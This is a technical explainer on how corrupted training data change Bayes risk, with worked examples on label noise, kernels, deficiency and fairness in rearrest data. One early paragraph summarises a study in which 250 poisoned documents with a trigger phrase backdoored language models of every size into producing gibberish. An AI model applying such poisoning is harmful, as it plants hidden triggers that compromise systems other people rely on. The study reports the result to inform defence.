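# How corrupted training data change the risk a learner can achieve, and what this means for AI safety

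## What are corrupted training data, and what is Bayes risk?

Corrupted training data are examples that differ from the data the model will later be evaluated on. For example, an X-ray may be labeled with the wrong diagnosis, a sensor may add noise to a reading, or someone may plant text on a web page. The learner gets only the corrupted version. Researchers in statistical learning theory study how much worse such a learner does than one with clean data. Their main measure is Bayes risk, the lowest expected loss that any available model can reach.

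Most large data sets are corrupted to some degree. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) lists some of the usual causes: data entry errors, diseases that even experts struggle to diagnose, and labels taken from crowd workers or an imperfect algorithm because checking everything by hand costs too much. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) gives the example of a learner who wants to diagnose patients as well as an expert does but has only the notes of the expert's apprentice.

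Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, far more than anyone has checked, and strangers can edit it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with a few malicious documents added to the training text. With 250 of these documents, models of every size tested produced gibberish whenever a chosen trigger phrase appeared. For the largest model, the documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An adversary who picks the documents can do things that random error can't, but the result still shows that a model can be compromised when nearly all of its training data are fine.

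All of this damage happens before training ends. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes it from attacks on a finished model. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or modifies training samples, while in evasion, the attacker modifies the inputs to a deployed model. Doctoring a stop sign so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign is evasion, even if the system was trained on flawless data. Corruption here always means corruption of the training data.

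### Loss, risk and the best available model

In supervised learning the learner receives pairs (x, y), each an input with its label, and chooses a function h that predicts the label from the input. The clean distribution P is the distribution of inputs and labels on which the finished model has to perform. A loss ℓ(h(x), y) is a number for how bad the prediction h(x) is when the true label is y. The simplest is zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a mistake. The clean risk of h is its average loss over examples from P:

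R(h) = the expected value of ℓ(h(x), y) when (x, y) comes from P.

Under zero-one loss this is just the error rate.

A learner chooses h from some model class H, for instance all straight-line boundaries, or all neural networks with a given architecture. The Bayes risk is the lowest value of R(h) that any h in H attains or approaches. Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2023), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, define a learning problem as a loss, a model class and a distribution. They note that the loss and the class can be merged into the minimisation set ℓ∘H, which contains the function (x, y) ↦ ℓ(h(x), y) for each h in H. This set is useful later because corrupting the data turns out to be equivalent to changing the set.

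When H contains every possible function, the Bayes risk is unconstrained. The posterior η(x) is the probability that the label is 1 given the input x. The best rule predicts 1 wherever η(x) is at least one half and 0 elsewhere. Its probability of error at x is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), and the Bayes risk is the average of this probability over inputs. The Bayes risk is usually above zero because inputs rarely determine the label completely.

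A constraint on H can greatly change how useful a noisy report is. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) compares two noisy reports of a label for people in two groups. The first has the same error rate in both groups. The second is perfect for one group and has twice the first report's error rate for the other. A decision maker who may use any rule gets the same Bayes risk from either report, at least for the natural loss and prior. But if the rule must satisfy equalised odds, a fairness condition that requires equal error rates across groups, the second report becomes worthless, because the only rules that comply are those that don't use the data.

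Bayes risk is the risk a learner could reach with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so a real learner's risk will probably be somewhat higher. In the example below, "the learned rule" is the rule a learner would settle on with unlimited data from the corrupted source.

### A corruption as a table of probabilities

The training data come from a corrupted distribution P̃, which a Markov kernel connects to the clean distribution P. For each clean example, the kernel gives the probabilities of what the learner observes in its place. When there are finitely many possibilities, the kernel is a table with one column for each possible clean value and one row for each possible observed value, and every column sums to 1. In the smallest example that Iacovissi and colleagues give, a true 1 stays a 1 with probability 0.7 and a true 0 becomes a 1 with probability 0.5. Multiplying the table by the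 clean probabilities gives the corrupted ones.

The larger example is predicting reoffending. Courts and researchers see who gets rearrested, which is a corrupted version of who reoffends. US surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, yet black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it, so the kernel must depend on the group. Suppose, for illustration, that the groups are equally large, half of each group reoffends, 10% of black reoffenders and 20% of white reoffenders escape rearrest, and the police never arrest anyone who did not reoffend. The recorded rates are then 45% for the black group and 40% for the white group. A learner trained on these records would find a difference between the groups that does not exist in the clean distribution.

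The standard measure of how far such a corruption has moved the distribution is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the reoffending example it is 0.075, because the event "the label is no" has probability 0.5 under the clean distribution and 0.575 under the corrupted one, and no other event has a larger gap. Under zero-one loss, a rule's error rate is the probability of the event "this rule makes a mistake", so no rule's error rate can differ between P and P̃ by more than the total variation distance.

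### Two corruptions of one small problem

Take two inputs, a and b, that are equally likely. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 when the input is a, and with probability 0.2 when it is b. One can think of a and b as a positive and a negative result on a medical test and of label 1 as illness. The best rule predicts 1 on a and 0 on b. It is wrong for 10% of the a's and 20% of the b's, so its risk is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15, and this is the unconstrained Bayes risk. (If the model class held only the two constant rules, the Bayes risk would be 0.45.)

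We consider two ways of corrupting the labels. In case S (symmetric), each label flips with probability 0.2. In case M (missed positives), half of the true 1s are recorded as 0s, and the true 0s are unchanged.

| | True label 1 | True label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Case S, recorded as 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Case S, recorded as 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Case M, recorded as 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Case M, recorded as 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

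Case M is common. For example, a disease register lists confirmed cases, and an analyst treats everyone else as healthy. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning from Positive Unlabeled (PU) Data* (2024) states that treating unlabelled examples as negatives amounts to label noise that affects only the positives.

The corrupted posteriors follow from a formula in Cannings and colleagues. If a true 1 turns into a 0 with probability ρ₁, and a true 0 into a 1 with probability ρ₀, then

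η̃(x) = η(x)(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − η(x))ρ₀.

In case S this gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 at a, and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 at b. In case M it halves both posteriors, to 0.45 and 0.10. With two inputs and two labels there are only four deterministic rules, so we can write out the risk of each.

| Rule | Clean risk | Risk on case S data | Risk on case M data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on a, 0 on b | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.325 |
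| Always 1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.725 |
| Always 0 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.275 |
| 0 on a, 1 on b | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.675 |

The corrupted Bayes risk is the smallest number in the relevant column: 0.29 in case S and 0.275 in case M.

In case S the rule that attains it is the same rule as before, so the learner still reaches a clean risk of 0.15 despite seeing many wrong labels. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, show that when there are two classes and every label flips with the same probability σ, the risk of any rule on the noisy data is its clean risk times (1 − 2σ), plus σ. With σ = 0.2, each entry in the case S column is 0.6 times the clean entry plus 0.2. The differences between rules shrink, so the rules are harder to tell apart in a small sample, but their order stays the same. Toner and Storkey also trained a neural network on images of handwritten digits, corrupting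 36% of the labels symmetrically, and plotted its noisy accuracy against its clean accuracy after each pass through the data. The points fell almost exactly on the line predicted by the many-class version of the formula. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) notes that in the two-class problem the best rule stays the same at any flip rate below one half. At one half, the labels carry no information about the true class.

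An algorithm may fail to learn the best rule even when label noise leaves that rule unchanged. Cannings and colleagues simulated a problem in which one class was nine times as common as the other, flipped 30% of the training labels, and tested on clean labels. The Bayes risk was 7.0%. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines got close to it as the training sample grew. Linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class, did very well when trained on clean labels, but when trained on noisy labels its error stayed clearly above the Bayes risk however much data it had.

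Case M goes wrong at the level of the best rule itself. The posterior at a has dropped from 0.9 to 0.45, just under one half, so the rule that fits the records best predicts 0 for everyone. Its clean risk is 0.55. That is worse than tossing a coin, and in the medical reading it means that the model misses every sick patient. The main theorem in Cannings and colleagues identifies the input at which this happens. Provided that ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1, the best prediction at x survives when

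(ρ₁ − ρ₀) / ((2η(x) − 1)(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)) < 1.

In case S, the numerator is zero, so the condition holds everywhere. In case M, the left side is negative at b, where the prediction is safe, and equals 0.5/(0.8 × 0.5) = 1.25 at a, where the prediction isn't safe.

The labels in case M still contain the information the learner needs. When the noise depends only on the true class, the best rule for the noisy data differs from the best clean rule only in its cut-off, a fact that *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) builds on. In case M every posterior has halved, so lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.25 recovers the best clean rule. To choose that cut-off, though, someone has to know that the posteriors have halved.

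### Why the corrupted Bayes risk does not measure harm

The corrupted Bayes risk is the lowest error anyone can achieve at predicting the records. It is lower in case M (0.275) than in case S (0.29), so by this measure case M is the milder corruption. The clean risk of the learned rule is how often that rule is wrong about the truth, which is the error that people who use the model will experience. Case M raises this risk greatly, while case S does not raise it.

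The two can even move in opposite directions. Let the share of positives that go missing rise gradually from zero. Up to a share of 4/9, or about 44%, the learned rule stays the same and its clean risk stays at 0.15, while the corrupted Bayes risk climbs to about 0.31. Just past that point the posterior at a slips below one half and the clean risk jumps to 0.55 in a single step. From there on the corrupted Bayes risk falls. When all the positives have gone missing it reaches zero, since a data set in which every label is 0 is perfectly predictable. It is also useless. (There is a well-known theorem that noise cannot lower the Bayes risk, and van Rooyen gives a recent treatment of it. It concerns noise in what the decision maker observes while the quantity to predict stays fixed. In case M the noise falls on the thing that the learner is trying to predict.)

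Total variation distance is a slightly better warning, at 0.14 for case S and 0.275 for case M, but it is still crude. Symmetric flips at a rate of 0.45 would move the distribution by 0.315, more than case M does, without changing the learned rule.

Developers usually test a model on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. If the source is corrupted, the test estimates the risk on the records. A developer who compared the models from case S and case M this way would measure error rates of about 29% and 27.5%, and would ship the model with the lower rate, which never detects anything. The test can also make a good model look bad. Toner and Storkey show eight pictures that a web scraper collected as chihuahuas, half of which are muffins. A classifier that gets every picture right scores 50% against the scraped labels.

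They also proved that the model that scores best on noisy data is certain to be the best on clean data, whatever the distribution and set of candidate models, only if the label noise is uniform and symmetric, at a rate low enough to leave the most probable class unchanged. In one experiment with asymmetric noise that affected 42% of the labels, choosing a decision tree's depth by its noisy accuracy gave a clean accuracy 18% below the best available. Neural networks trained on the same data did much better, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't always lead to a bad result.

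More data from the same source would not help in case M. Suppose instead that nobody had corrupted the data and the true probability of label 1 was 0.45 at a and 0.10 at b. The training data would have exactly the same distribution as in case M, but always predicting 0 would be the best possible rule, with a risk of 0.275. In case M, the same rule has a risk of 0.55. The learner cannot tell from the sample alone which situation it is in. It also needs some knowledge of how the labels were produced, or a set of examples that someone has checked.

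## What kinds of corruption are there?

Researchers have proposed so many models of corrupted data that *A Theory of Data Corruption*, an online summary of work by Iacovissi and colleagues, calls them a zoo. Some have more than one name. Iacovissi and colleagues sort the models by which parts of the clean example the Markov kernel's output depends on and which parts the kernel changes. An example has only two parts, the input and the label, so there are few categories.

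A corruption is simple if it changes one part and depends only on that part. It is 1-dependent if it replaces one part on the basis of the other alone, and 2-dependent if it changes one part on the basis of both. A joint corruption depends on both parts and changes both. (Two further types change both parts on the basis of one.)

| Type | Depends on | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, label | Label | Label | A clerk mistypes one diagnosis in fifty |
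| Simple, attribute | Input | Input | A sensor adds noise to its readings |
| 1-dependent, label | Input | Label | A program labels photographs from the pixels alone |
| 1-dependent, attribute | Label | Input | An image generator draws a new picture for each label |
| 2-dependent, label | Both | Label | Doctors miss a disease more often in young patients |
| 2-dependent, attribute | Both | Input | An attacker alters each training image to suit its content and its label |
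| Joint | Both | Both | A filing error replaces a patient's whole record |

The type of corruption matters because corrupting the labels is equivalent to changing the loss, while corrupting the inputs generally also affects the model class.

### Where the familiar models fit

The best-studied models are simple label corruptions. Random classification noise flips every label with the same probability, as in case S above. Class-conditional noise allows a different flip probability for each true class, as in case M. With more than two classes, the kernel is a larger table. In one variant, the annotator names a class that the example does not belong to, so the table's diagonal, which holds the probabilities of recording the true class, is all zeros.

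In instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label varies with the input. For example, a blurry photograph is harder to label than a sharp one. Iacovissi and colleagues class this noise as 1-dependent because the flip probability depends only on the input. That seems slightly wrong, because a flipped label also depends on the original label. A kernel that depends only on the input can only write new labels, like the program in the table. Flips whose rate varies with the input are therefore 2-dependent, as is the more general noise in which the rate varies with both the input and the true label.

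Attribute noise covers errors in the inputs when the labels are intact. In *Learning from almost nothing*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) study how neural networks tolerate very heavy attribute noise. Missing values also count as attribute noise, and the reason they are missing matters. If a lab loses test tubes by accident, the values are missing completely at random. If a doctor orders a blood test only for patients over 60, the gaps depend on age, which is still recorded, and statisticians confusingly call this missing at random. If a scale fails above 150 kilograms, the gaps depend on the missing weight itself, and the values are missing not at random.

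Distribution shifts need more complicated kernels than their definitions suggest. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. In the earlier problem, the inputs a and b are equally likely, and the label is 1 with probability 0.9 at a and 0.2 at b. Suppose covariate shift raises the share of a's in the training data to 80%. Attribute noise that records 60% of the b's as a's would produce the same share, but the moved examples would keep their old labels, and the probability of label 1 at a would fall from 0.9 to about 0.64. To produce covariate shift, the kernel must also give each moved example a new label, drawn with the probabilities for its new input. Iacovissi and colleagues therefore treat covariate shift as a corruption of both the input and the label.

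With unlimited data, covariate shift does no harm if the model class contains the best rule and every input still appears in training, because the best prediction at each input stays the same. It matters when the class is too small, because the learner then has to choose which inputs to get wrong. If the class contained only the two constant rules, and 80% of the training inputs were b, the learner would choose "always 0", with a clean risk of 0.55 instead of 0.45.

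In target shift, the share of each label changes but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, a developer might train a model on screening data, where illness is rare, and then use it on patients who have symptoms. In the two-input problem, 55% of the labels are 1. If only 10% of the training labels were 1, with nothing else changed, the probability of label 1 at a would be 0.45 and the learner would predict 0 everywhere. Case M gave the same probability at a because half the positives were mislabeled, whereas here every label is correct.

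Iacovissi and colleagues conclude that more complex corruptions are more detrimental. This is plausible if it means they are harder to repair, since a complex kernel is harder to estimate and undo. But more complex corruptions don't always do more harm. Case M is a simple corruption and produces a model that misses every patient, while a 2-dependent corruption that randomly alters one label in a million would probably have no noticeable effect.

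### Rearrest as a record of reoffence

The reoffending example that Iacovissi and colleagues use is a 2-dependent label corruption. Each combination of group and outcome has a clean probability of 10/40. Arrests miss 1/10 of black reoffenders and 1/5 of white ones, which moves a probability of 1/40 from "yes" to "no" in the black group and 2/40 in the white group.

| Group and outcome | Clean: reoffends | Corrupted: rearrested |
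|---|---|---|
| Black, yes | 10/40 | 9/40 |
| Black, no | 10/40 | 11/40 |
| White, yes | 10/40 | 8/40 |
| White, no | 10/40 | 12/40 |

No simple label corruption could produce the right-hand column, because it would treat the two groups alike. Both groups start at one half, so both would end up with the same recorded rate.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examines this problem in the risk scores that US courts use. Developers train and evaluate these scores on outcomes such as rearrest because nobody observes reoffending directly. A score that looks fair with respect to rearrest can be unfair with respect to reoffending. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues likewise that COMPAS, the best known of these scores, is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. It adds that the police also apprehend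 people who did not offend. The example leaves this out, which affects what one can infer about the kernel.

### Why some kernel always exists

Iacovissi and colleagues prove that their framework is exhaustive, meaning that for any clean distribution and any corrupted one, some kernel turns the first into the second. The proof uses couplings. A coupling of P and P̃ is a joint distribution over pairs of a clean and a corrupted example, where the clean examples on their own follow P and the corrupted ones follow P̃. Dividing the probability of each pair by the probability of its clean example gives a kernel, and multiplying the kernel by that same probability gives back the coupling. Kernels and couplings therefore correspond one to one, except that a kernel can do anything to clean examples that never occur. A coupling always exists, because one can draw the two examples independently.

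Most of the taxonomy assumes that, for a given clean example, corruption changes the input and the label independently. A filing error that replaces a whole record violates this assumption, because the input and label change together or not at all. The taxonomy is therefore exhaustive only with an extra class for joint kernels that don't split into an input part and a label part.

The result also doesn't show how the data went wrong, because a kernel exists for every pair of distributions. The independent coupling corresponds to one that discards the clean example and draws a fresh one from P̃. There are usually many other kernels too. All three in the table below turn the clean reoffending distribution into one with probabilities 9/40, 11/40, 8/40 and 12/40. Each cell gives the percentage with a rearrest on record, first for the black group and then for the white group.

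| Kernel | Among reoffenders | Among non-reoffenders | Overall, if half reoffend | Overall, if a fifth reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed arrests | 90, 80 | 0, 0 | 45, 40 | 18, 16 |
| Wrongful arrests | 70, 70 | 20, 10 | 45, 40 | 30, 22 |
| Group only | 45, 40 | 45, 40 | 45, 40 | 45, 40 |

Under "missed arrests", white reoffenders escape arrest twice as often as black reoffenders. Under "wrongful arrests", reoffenders of both groups escape arrest equally often, but the police arrest innocent black people at twice the rate of innocent white people. Under "group only", the record depends only on race and chance, not on what the individual did. This last kernel is 1-dependent, while the other two are 2-dependent, so the type is a property of the kernel and not of the two distributions.

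We cannot tell these kernels apart from rearrest records, however many we have, even if we also know the true reoffence rate in each group. We would have to find out what particular people did and compare it with their records. If reoffending fell to a fifth in both groups, the three kernels would give quite different recorded rates, as the last column shows, and a correction based on the wrong kernel would fail.

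A kernel can also hide intermediate steps. Suppose a disease register misses half of all cases, as in case M, and a typist then flips a fifth of the entries. Multiplying the two tables gives a single kernel in which a true 1 appears as a 1 with probability 0.5 and a true 0 appears as a 1 with probability 0.2. This combined table is correct, but it doesn't show that more accurate typing would reduce the errors.

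Iacovissi and colleagues define a corruption without requiring that the kernel be known, but their later results assume that it is. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) instead starts from the mechanism, describing which attributes influence which errors. For instance, the description might say that the labels of one demographic group are always correct. A program then searches for the settings that damage the model most. This requires more knowledge at the outset, but the search finds a corruption process that could actually occur.

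### Selection bias and mixed classes

Data can also mislead when nobody has altered any examples. Suppose that half of a hospital's files belong to young patients and half to old ones, and a flood destroys half of the old patients' files. Two thirds of the surviving files belong to young patients. Selection bias is usually defined using weights. Here, the flood multiplies the probability of a young patient by 4/3 and that of an old patient by 2/3.

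These weights don't form a Markov kernel. A kernel distributes a total probability of 1 over the possible outcomes for each clean example, so it can't leave a young patient's file unchanged with probability 4/3. Iacovissi and colleagues prove that the weights act as a kernel only if they all equal 1, in which case there is no bias. The exhaustiveness result still holds, because a kernel that changes a third of the old patients' files into young patients' files gives the right distribution, even though the flood removed files rather than altering them.

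Another common definition uses a yes-or-no variable to mark whether each example was included in the data. Iacovissi and colleagues find a kernel for this version, but that kernel does not depend on the clean example and draws a new one from the biased distribution. They warn against treating the two definitions as interchangeable.

The model of mutually contaminated distributions has a similar problem. The learner receives several piles of examples, each a mixture of the true classes. In learning from positive and unlabelled data, for example, one pile holds confirmed positives and the other holds both positives and negatives. The definition specifies the proportion of each true class in each pile. In case M, true positives make up all of the pile of recorded 1s and 38% of the pile of recorded 0s. A kernel instead needs the probability that an example from a given true class ends up in each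 pile.

To convert between class-conditional noise and mutual contamination, you need to know the relative sizes of the piles, which the definition of mutual contamination doesn't specify. A researcher may collect 1,000 examples for each pile whatever the proportions in the population. Iacovissi and colleagues therefore reject the claim that class-conditional noise is a special case of mutual contamination. The two can be equivalent in some settings, but as originally defined they act on different things.

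### An adversary who sees the sample

A fixed kernel acts on each example separately, so the training data are independent draws from one distribution P̃. This fails if an adversary looks at the sample before altering it, as the malicious and nasty noise models of learning theory allow. Suppose a training set contains 100 examples of the same input, each with probability 0.55 of having label 1, and the adversary wants most of these labels to be 0. If 54 of the labels are 1, the adversary flips 5 of them. If 58 are 1, it flips 9. If 47 are 1, it can leave these examples alone and use its corruption budget on other examples.

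The learner will usually find exactly 49 ones, whereas with independent draws the number would typically vary by about 5 in either direction. How one example is changed now depends on all the others, so no single P̃ describes how the data arose. A kernel could still map whole data sets to whole data sets, but the taxonomy would not classify it because it only covers changes to single examples.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, call such an adversary adaptive, and use "oblivious" for one who can only corrupt the distribution in advance. They found that, under all reasonable noise models, the adaptive adversary is essentially no more powerful against algorithms that use the data only to estimate averages. If adversaries can only add examples, the same holds for every algorithm.

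Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, then settled the general case. They showed that any algorithm that succeeds against an oblivious adversary also succeeds against an adaptive one if it runs on a random subset of a larger sample that the adversary has corrupted. This works roughly because the adversary can't know which examples the algorithm will use, so it can't coordinate its changes. The size of the larger sample need only be polynomial in the size of the original.

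This helps the theory of fixed distributions a good deal, but a polynomial increase in sample size can be large. If the new sample size had to be the square of the old one, an algorithm that needed 10,000 examples would need 100 million. The original guarantee must also cover every P̃ that the oblivious adversary could choose. A method designed for one particular kernel, such as symmetric label flips, has no such guarantee.

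Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, show that learning algorithms that are optimal on independent data break down even when an adversary only adds correctly labelled examples, which look helpful. They attribute this to the algorithms relying too much on exchangeability, the property that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. Algorithms based on uniform convergence, which means that every model's error on the sample is close to its true error, keep their guarantees.

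## What does corruption do to the best achievable risk?

Two theorems describe how corruption affects the Bayes risk when a fixed kernel turns the clean distribution into the corrupted one. By the data processing inequality, noise in what a decision maker observes can't lower the unconstrained Bayes risk. The data processing equality, which holds for every kernel, shows that learning from corrupted data is equivalent to learning from clean data with a different objective.

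### Why a noisy observation cannot be better than a clean one

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether a patient is ill, using either a test result or a copy of it typed by a careless clerk. A doctor with the test result could roll dice to imitate the clerk's typing errors, then decide as they would from the copy, with the same error rate. Since the doctor can also choose not to roll the dice, the test result is at least as good as the copy.

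To state this formally, let an experiment e be a kernel that gives the probability of each observation for each value of an unknown θ, and let a decision rule d turn the observation into an action. Adding noise f produces the experiment f∘e, meaning e followed by f. Any rule d′ for the noisy observation has the same risk as the rule d′∘f for the clean one, which adds the noise and then applies d′. Therefore

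min over d of Risk(e, d) ≤ min over d′ of Risk(e, d′∘f) = min over d′ of Risk(f∘e, d′).

In classification, the unknown is the label and the observation is the input, so the inequality covers attribute noise. Suppose that in the earlier two-input problem, a is a positive test and b a negative one, and a clerk records each result incorrectly with probability 0.25. The probability of illness falls from 0.9 to 0.725 among recorded positives and rises from 0.2 to 0.375 among recorded negatives. The best rule for the recorded results still predicts 1 on a and 0 on b, but it is wrong 32.5% of the time instead of 15%.

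The inequality goes back to Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), which compares experiments in two ways. One experiment is more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, it lets the statistician attain every combination of expected losses that the second allows, a definition Blackwell credits to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. The first is sufficient for the second if adding randomness to its result reproduces the second's result. Blackwell proved that a sufficient experiment is more informative, which is the data processing inequality, and proved the converse when the unknown has only two possible values. Sherman and Stein extended the converse to any experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction. The converse means that if one experiment is at least as useful as a second for every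 purpose, the second is statistically the same as a noisy copy of the first.

The inequality requires noise that doesn't depend on the unknown. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) points out that Blackwell's definition asks for one kernel that works for every value of the unknown. Noise that depends on the diagnosis could therefore break the inequality. Suppose a faulty program fills in every test result from the patient's diagnosis but reverses the codes, so that ill patients get a negative result and healthy patients a positive one. The corrupted Bayes risk is then zero, because the recorded result reveals the diagnosis perfectly. A learner would conclude that a negative test means illness, and on real patients this rule is wrong 85% of the time. In the taxonomy this is a 1-dependent attribute corruption, so the inequality covers only some corruptions of the inputs.

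### Deficiency

Blackwell's ordering often gives no answer, because for many pairs of experiments neither is a noisy copy of the other. The statistician Lucien Le Cam proposed deficiency in 1964 to measure how far an experiment is from being able to imitate another. To compute the deficiency of e relative to e′, one adds whatever noise f makes f∘e most like e′ and measures the total variation distance that remains, averaged over the prior π:

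ξ(e, e′) = min over f of the average over θ of V(f∘e(θ), e′(θ)).

Here V is total variation distance. If the deficiency ξ(e, e′) is zero, e can be used to simulate e′ exactly. Otherwise, for losses between 0 and 1, the Bayes risk with e exceeds the Bayes risk with e′ by at most ξ(e, e′).

The clean test has zero deficiency relative to the clerk's records. To find the deficiency of the records relative to the clean test, we process the records to resemble clean results as closely as possible. The clean test is positive for 81.8% of ill patients and 11.1% of healthy ones, while the records are positive for 65.9% and 30.6%. Changing some positives to negatives would bring the healthy group closer to its clean figure but move the ill group further away, and changing negatives to positives would do the opposite. The best choice is to leave the records unchanged. The remaining distances are 0.159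 for the ill and 0.194 for the healthy, and weighting them by 0.55 and 0.45 gives a deficiency of 0.175. The Bayes risk also rose by 0.175, from 0.15 to 0.325, so the bound is tight here.

By the randomization theorem, the deficiency is the smallest number that bounds the increase in the best achievable risk for every loss. It is therefore a worst case over every possible use of the data. For most losses the increase is smaller than the deficiency, and for a developer with one particular loss in mind it may be much smaller. Van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, gives a streamlined proof of the theorem and shows how to compute deficiency by linear programming.

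### What happens when the rules are restricted

The proof of the inequality assumes that the decision maker can use the rule d′∘f. A fixed model class may not contain that rule, and then noise can lower the risk. Suppose the input determines the label, and the class contains a single rule that always gives the wrong answer. Its risk is 1. If a clerk swaps the inputs a quarter of the time, the rule is right whenever there is a swap, so its risk falls to 0.75. In the two-input problem, the same noise lowers the risk of the rule that predicts 0 on a and 1 on b from 0.85 to 0.675.

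This can also happen with rules that someone might actually use. For example, a fire alarm might be set to sound when its sensor reads above 1, although the reading is only 0.8 during a fire and 0 otherwise. The alarm never sounds, so if there is a fire half the time, it is wrong half the time. Adding uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to the reading makes the alarm sound in 30% of fires and still never without one, so its error rate falls to 35%. Physicists call this effect stochastic resonance. An owner who could change the threshold would do better without the noise.

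Van Rooyen gives a condition under which a constrained inequality still holds. Whenever a rule is allowed on the noisy observation, adding the noise to the clean observation and then applying that rule must also be allowed. Constraints on the overall strategy, meaning the probability of each action given the truth, always satisfy this, because adding the noise oneself gives the same strategy as receiving a noisy observation. Fairness constraints are usually of this kind, and so is the requirement that an estimate be right on average. A limit on the form of the rule, such as a fixed neural network architecture, need not satisfy the condition. Van Rooyen leaves computational constraints to future work, so we can't yet conclude much about ordinary model classes from this result.

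The earlier equalised-odds example shows that a constrained inequality can reveal differences that the unconstrained one does not. Suppose the uniform report has an error rate of 10% in both groups, and the uneven report has 0% in one and 20% in the other. If label and group are independent coin flips, both reports give an unconstrained Bayes risk of 0.1.

Let p₁ be the probability of predicting 1 after a report of 1, and p₀ the probability of predicting 1 after a report of 0. With the uneven report, someone whose true label is 0 gets a prediction of 1 with probability p₀ in the accurate group and 0.8p₀ + 0.2p₁ in the other. Equalised odds requires these probabilities to match, so p₀ must equal p₁. The prediction then ignores the report, and the risk is 0.5. With the uniform report, the usual rule already satisfies equalised odds, and the risk stays at 0.1. Adding noise to a report cannot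 lower the constrained risk, so the uniform report is not a noisy copy of the uneven one.

The example depends heavily on the decision maker not seeing the group. If the group were visible, the decision maker could randomly reverse 20% of the reports in the accurate group. Both groups would then have a 20% error rate, and the risk would be 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Van Rooyen also defines a constrained deficiency, which compares two experiments after processing each to satisfy the constraint. It plays the same role as ordinary deficiency if further processing of an allowed action can't break the constraint and the allowed rules form a convex set. Van Rooyen says constrained deficiency is hard to compute even in small examples.

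### The data processing equality

Unlike the inequality, the equality also covers label noise. When there are finitely many possible examples, the proof takes three lines. The risk of a model h on the corrupted distribution is

R on P̃ = Σ P̃(x̃, ỹ) · ℓ(h(x̃), ỹ), summed over recorded examples (x̃, ỹ).

Each recorded example comes from some clean example (x, y), through the kernel κ, so

R on P̃ = Σ Σ P(x, y) · κ(x̃, ỹ | x, y) · ℓ(h(x̃), ỹ), summed over both.

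If we sum over the recorded examples first, we get

R on P̃ = Σ P(x, y) · κ(ℓ∘h)(x, y), where κ(ℓ∘h)(x, y) = Σ κ(x̃, ỹ | x, y) · ℓ(h(x̃), ỹ).

The function κ(ℓ∘h) gives, for each clean example, the average loss of h on the records that might appear in its place. The risk of ℓ∘h on the corrupted distribution therefore equals the risk of κ(ℓ∘h) on the clean one. This holds for every model in the class, so the lowest values are equal too:

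Bayes risk of ℓ∘H on P∘κ = Bayes risk of κ(ℓ∘H) on P.

Here P∘κ is another notation for P̃, and κ(ℓ∘H) is the minimisation set after the kernel has acted on every function in it. Williamson and Cranko (2024), in *Information Processing Equalities and the Information–Risk Bridge*, proved equalities of this kind for simple label and attribute corruptions, and Iacovissi and colleagues extended them to the rest of their taxonomy. The equality follows from swapping the order of two sums. It is useful because the right-hand side describes what the learner is optimising in terms of the clean distribution. It holds for each model separately, so it also applies to a neural network whose training stopped well short of the best model in its class.

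For simple label corruption, the kernel changes only the table of losses. In case S, each label flips with probability 0.2, and in case M, half of the true 1s appear as 0s. Averaging the zero-one loss over the possible recorded labels gives this table.

| True label and prediction | Clean loss | Case S | Case M |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 1, predict 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| True 1, predict 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
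| True 0, predict 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| True 0, predict 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In case S, a right answer has a loss of 0.2 and a wrong one has a loss of 0.8. The best clean rule is right 85% of the time, so its risk on the corrupted data is 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.29, as we found earlier by listing the rules. The loss is still lower for a right answer than for a wrong one, by the same amount in both classes, so the learner still chooses the same rule.

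In case M, the loss on a sick patient is 0.5 whether a rule catches or misses the disease, so a learner trained on these records gains nothing by detecting it. Sick patients add 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 to the risk of every rule, and the rules' risks differ only because of false alarms. Predicting 0 for everyone causes no false alarms, so it has the lowest risk, 0.275. The best clean rule has a risk of 0.325 because it causes false alarms for 5% of patients. A learner that predicts 0 for everyone is correctly minimizing risk on the corrupted records, which is a different problem from minimizing risk on clean ones.

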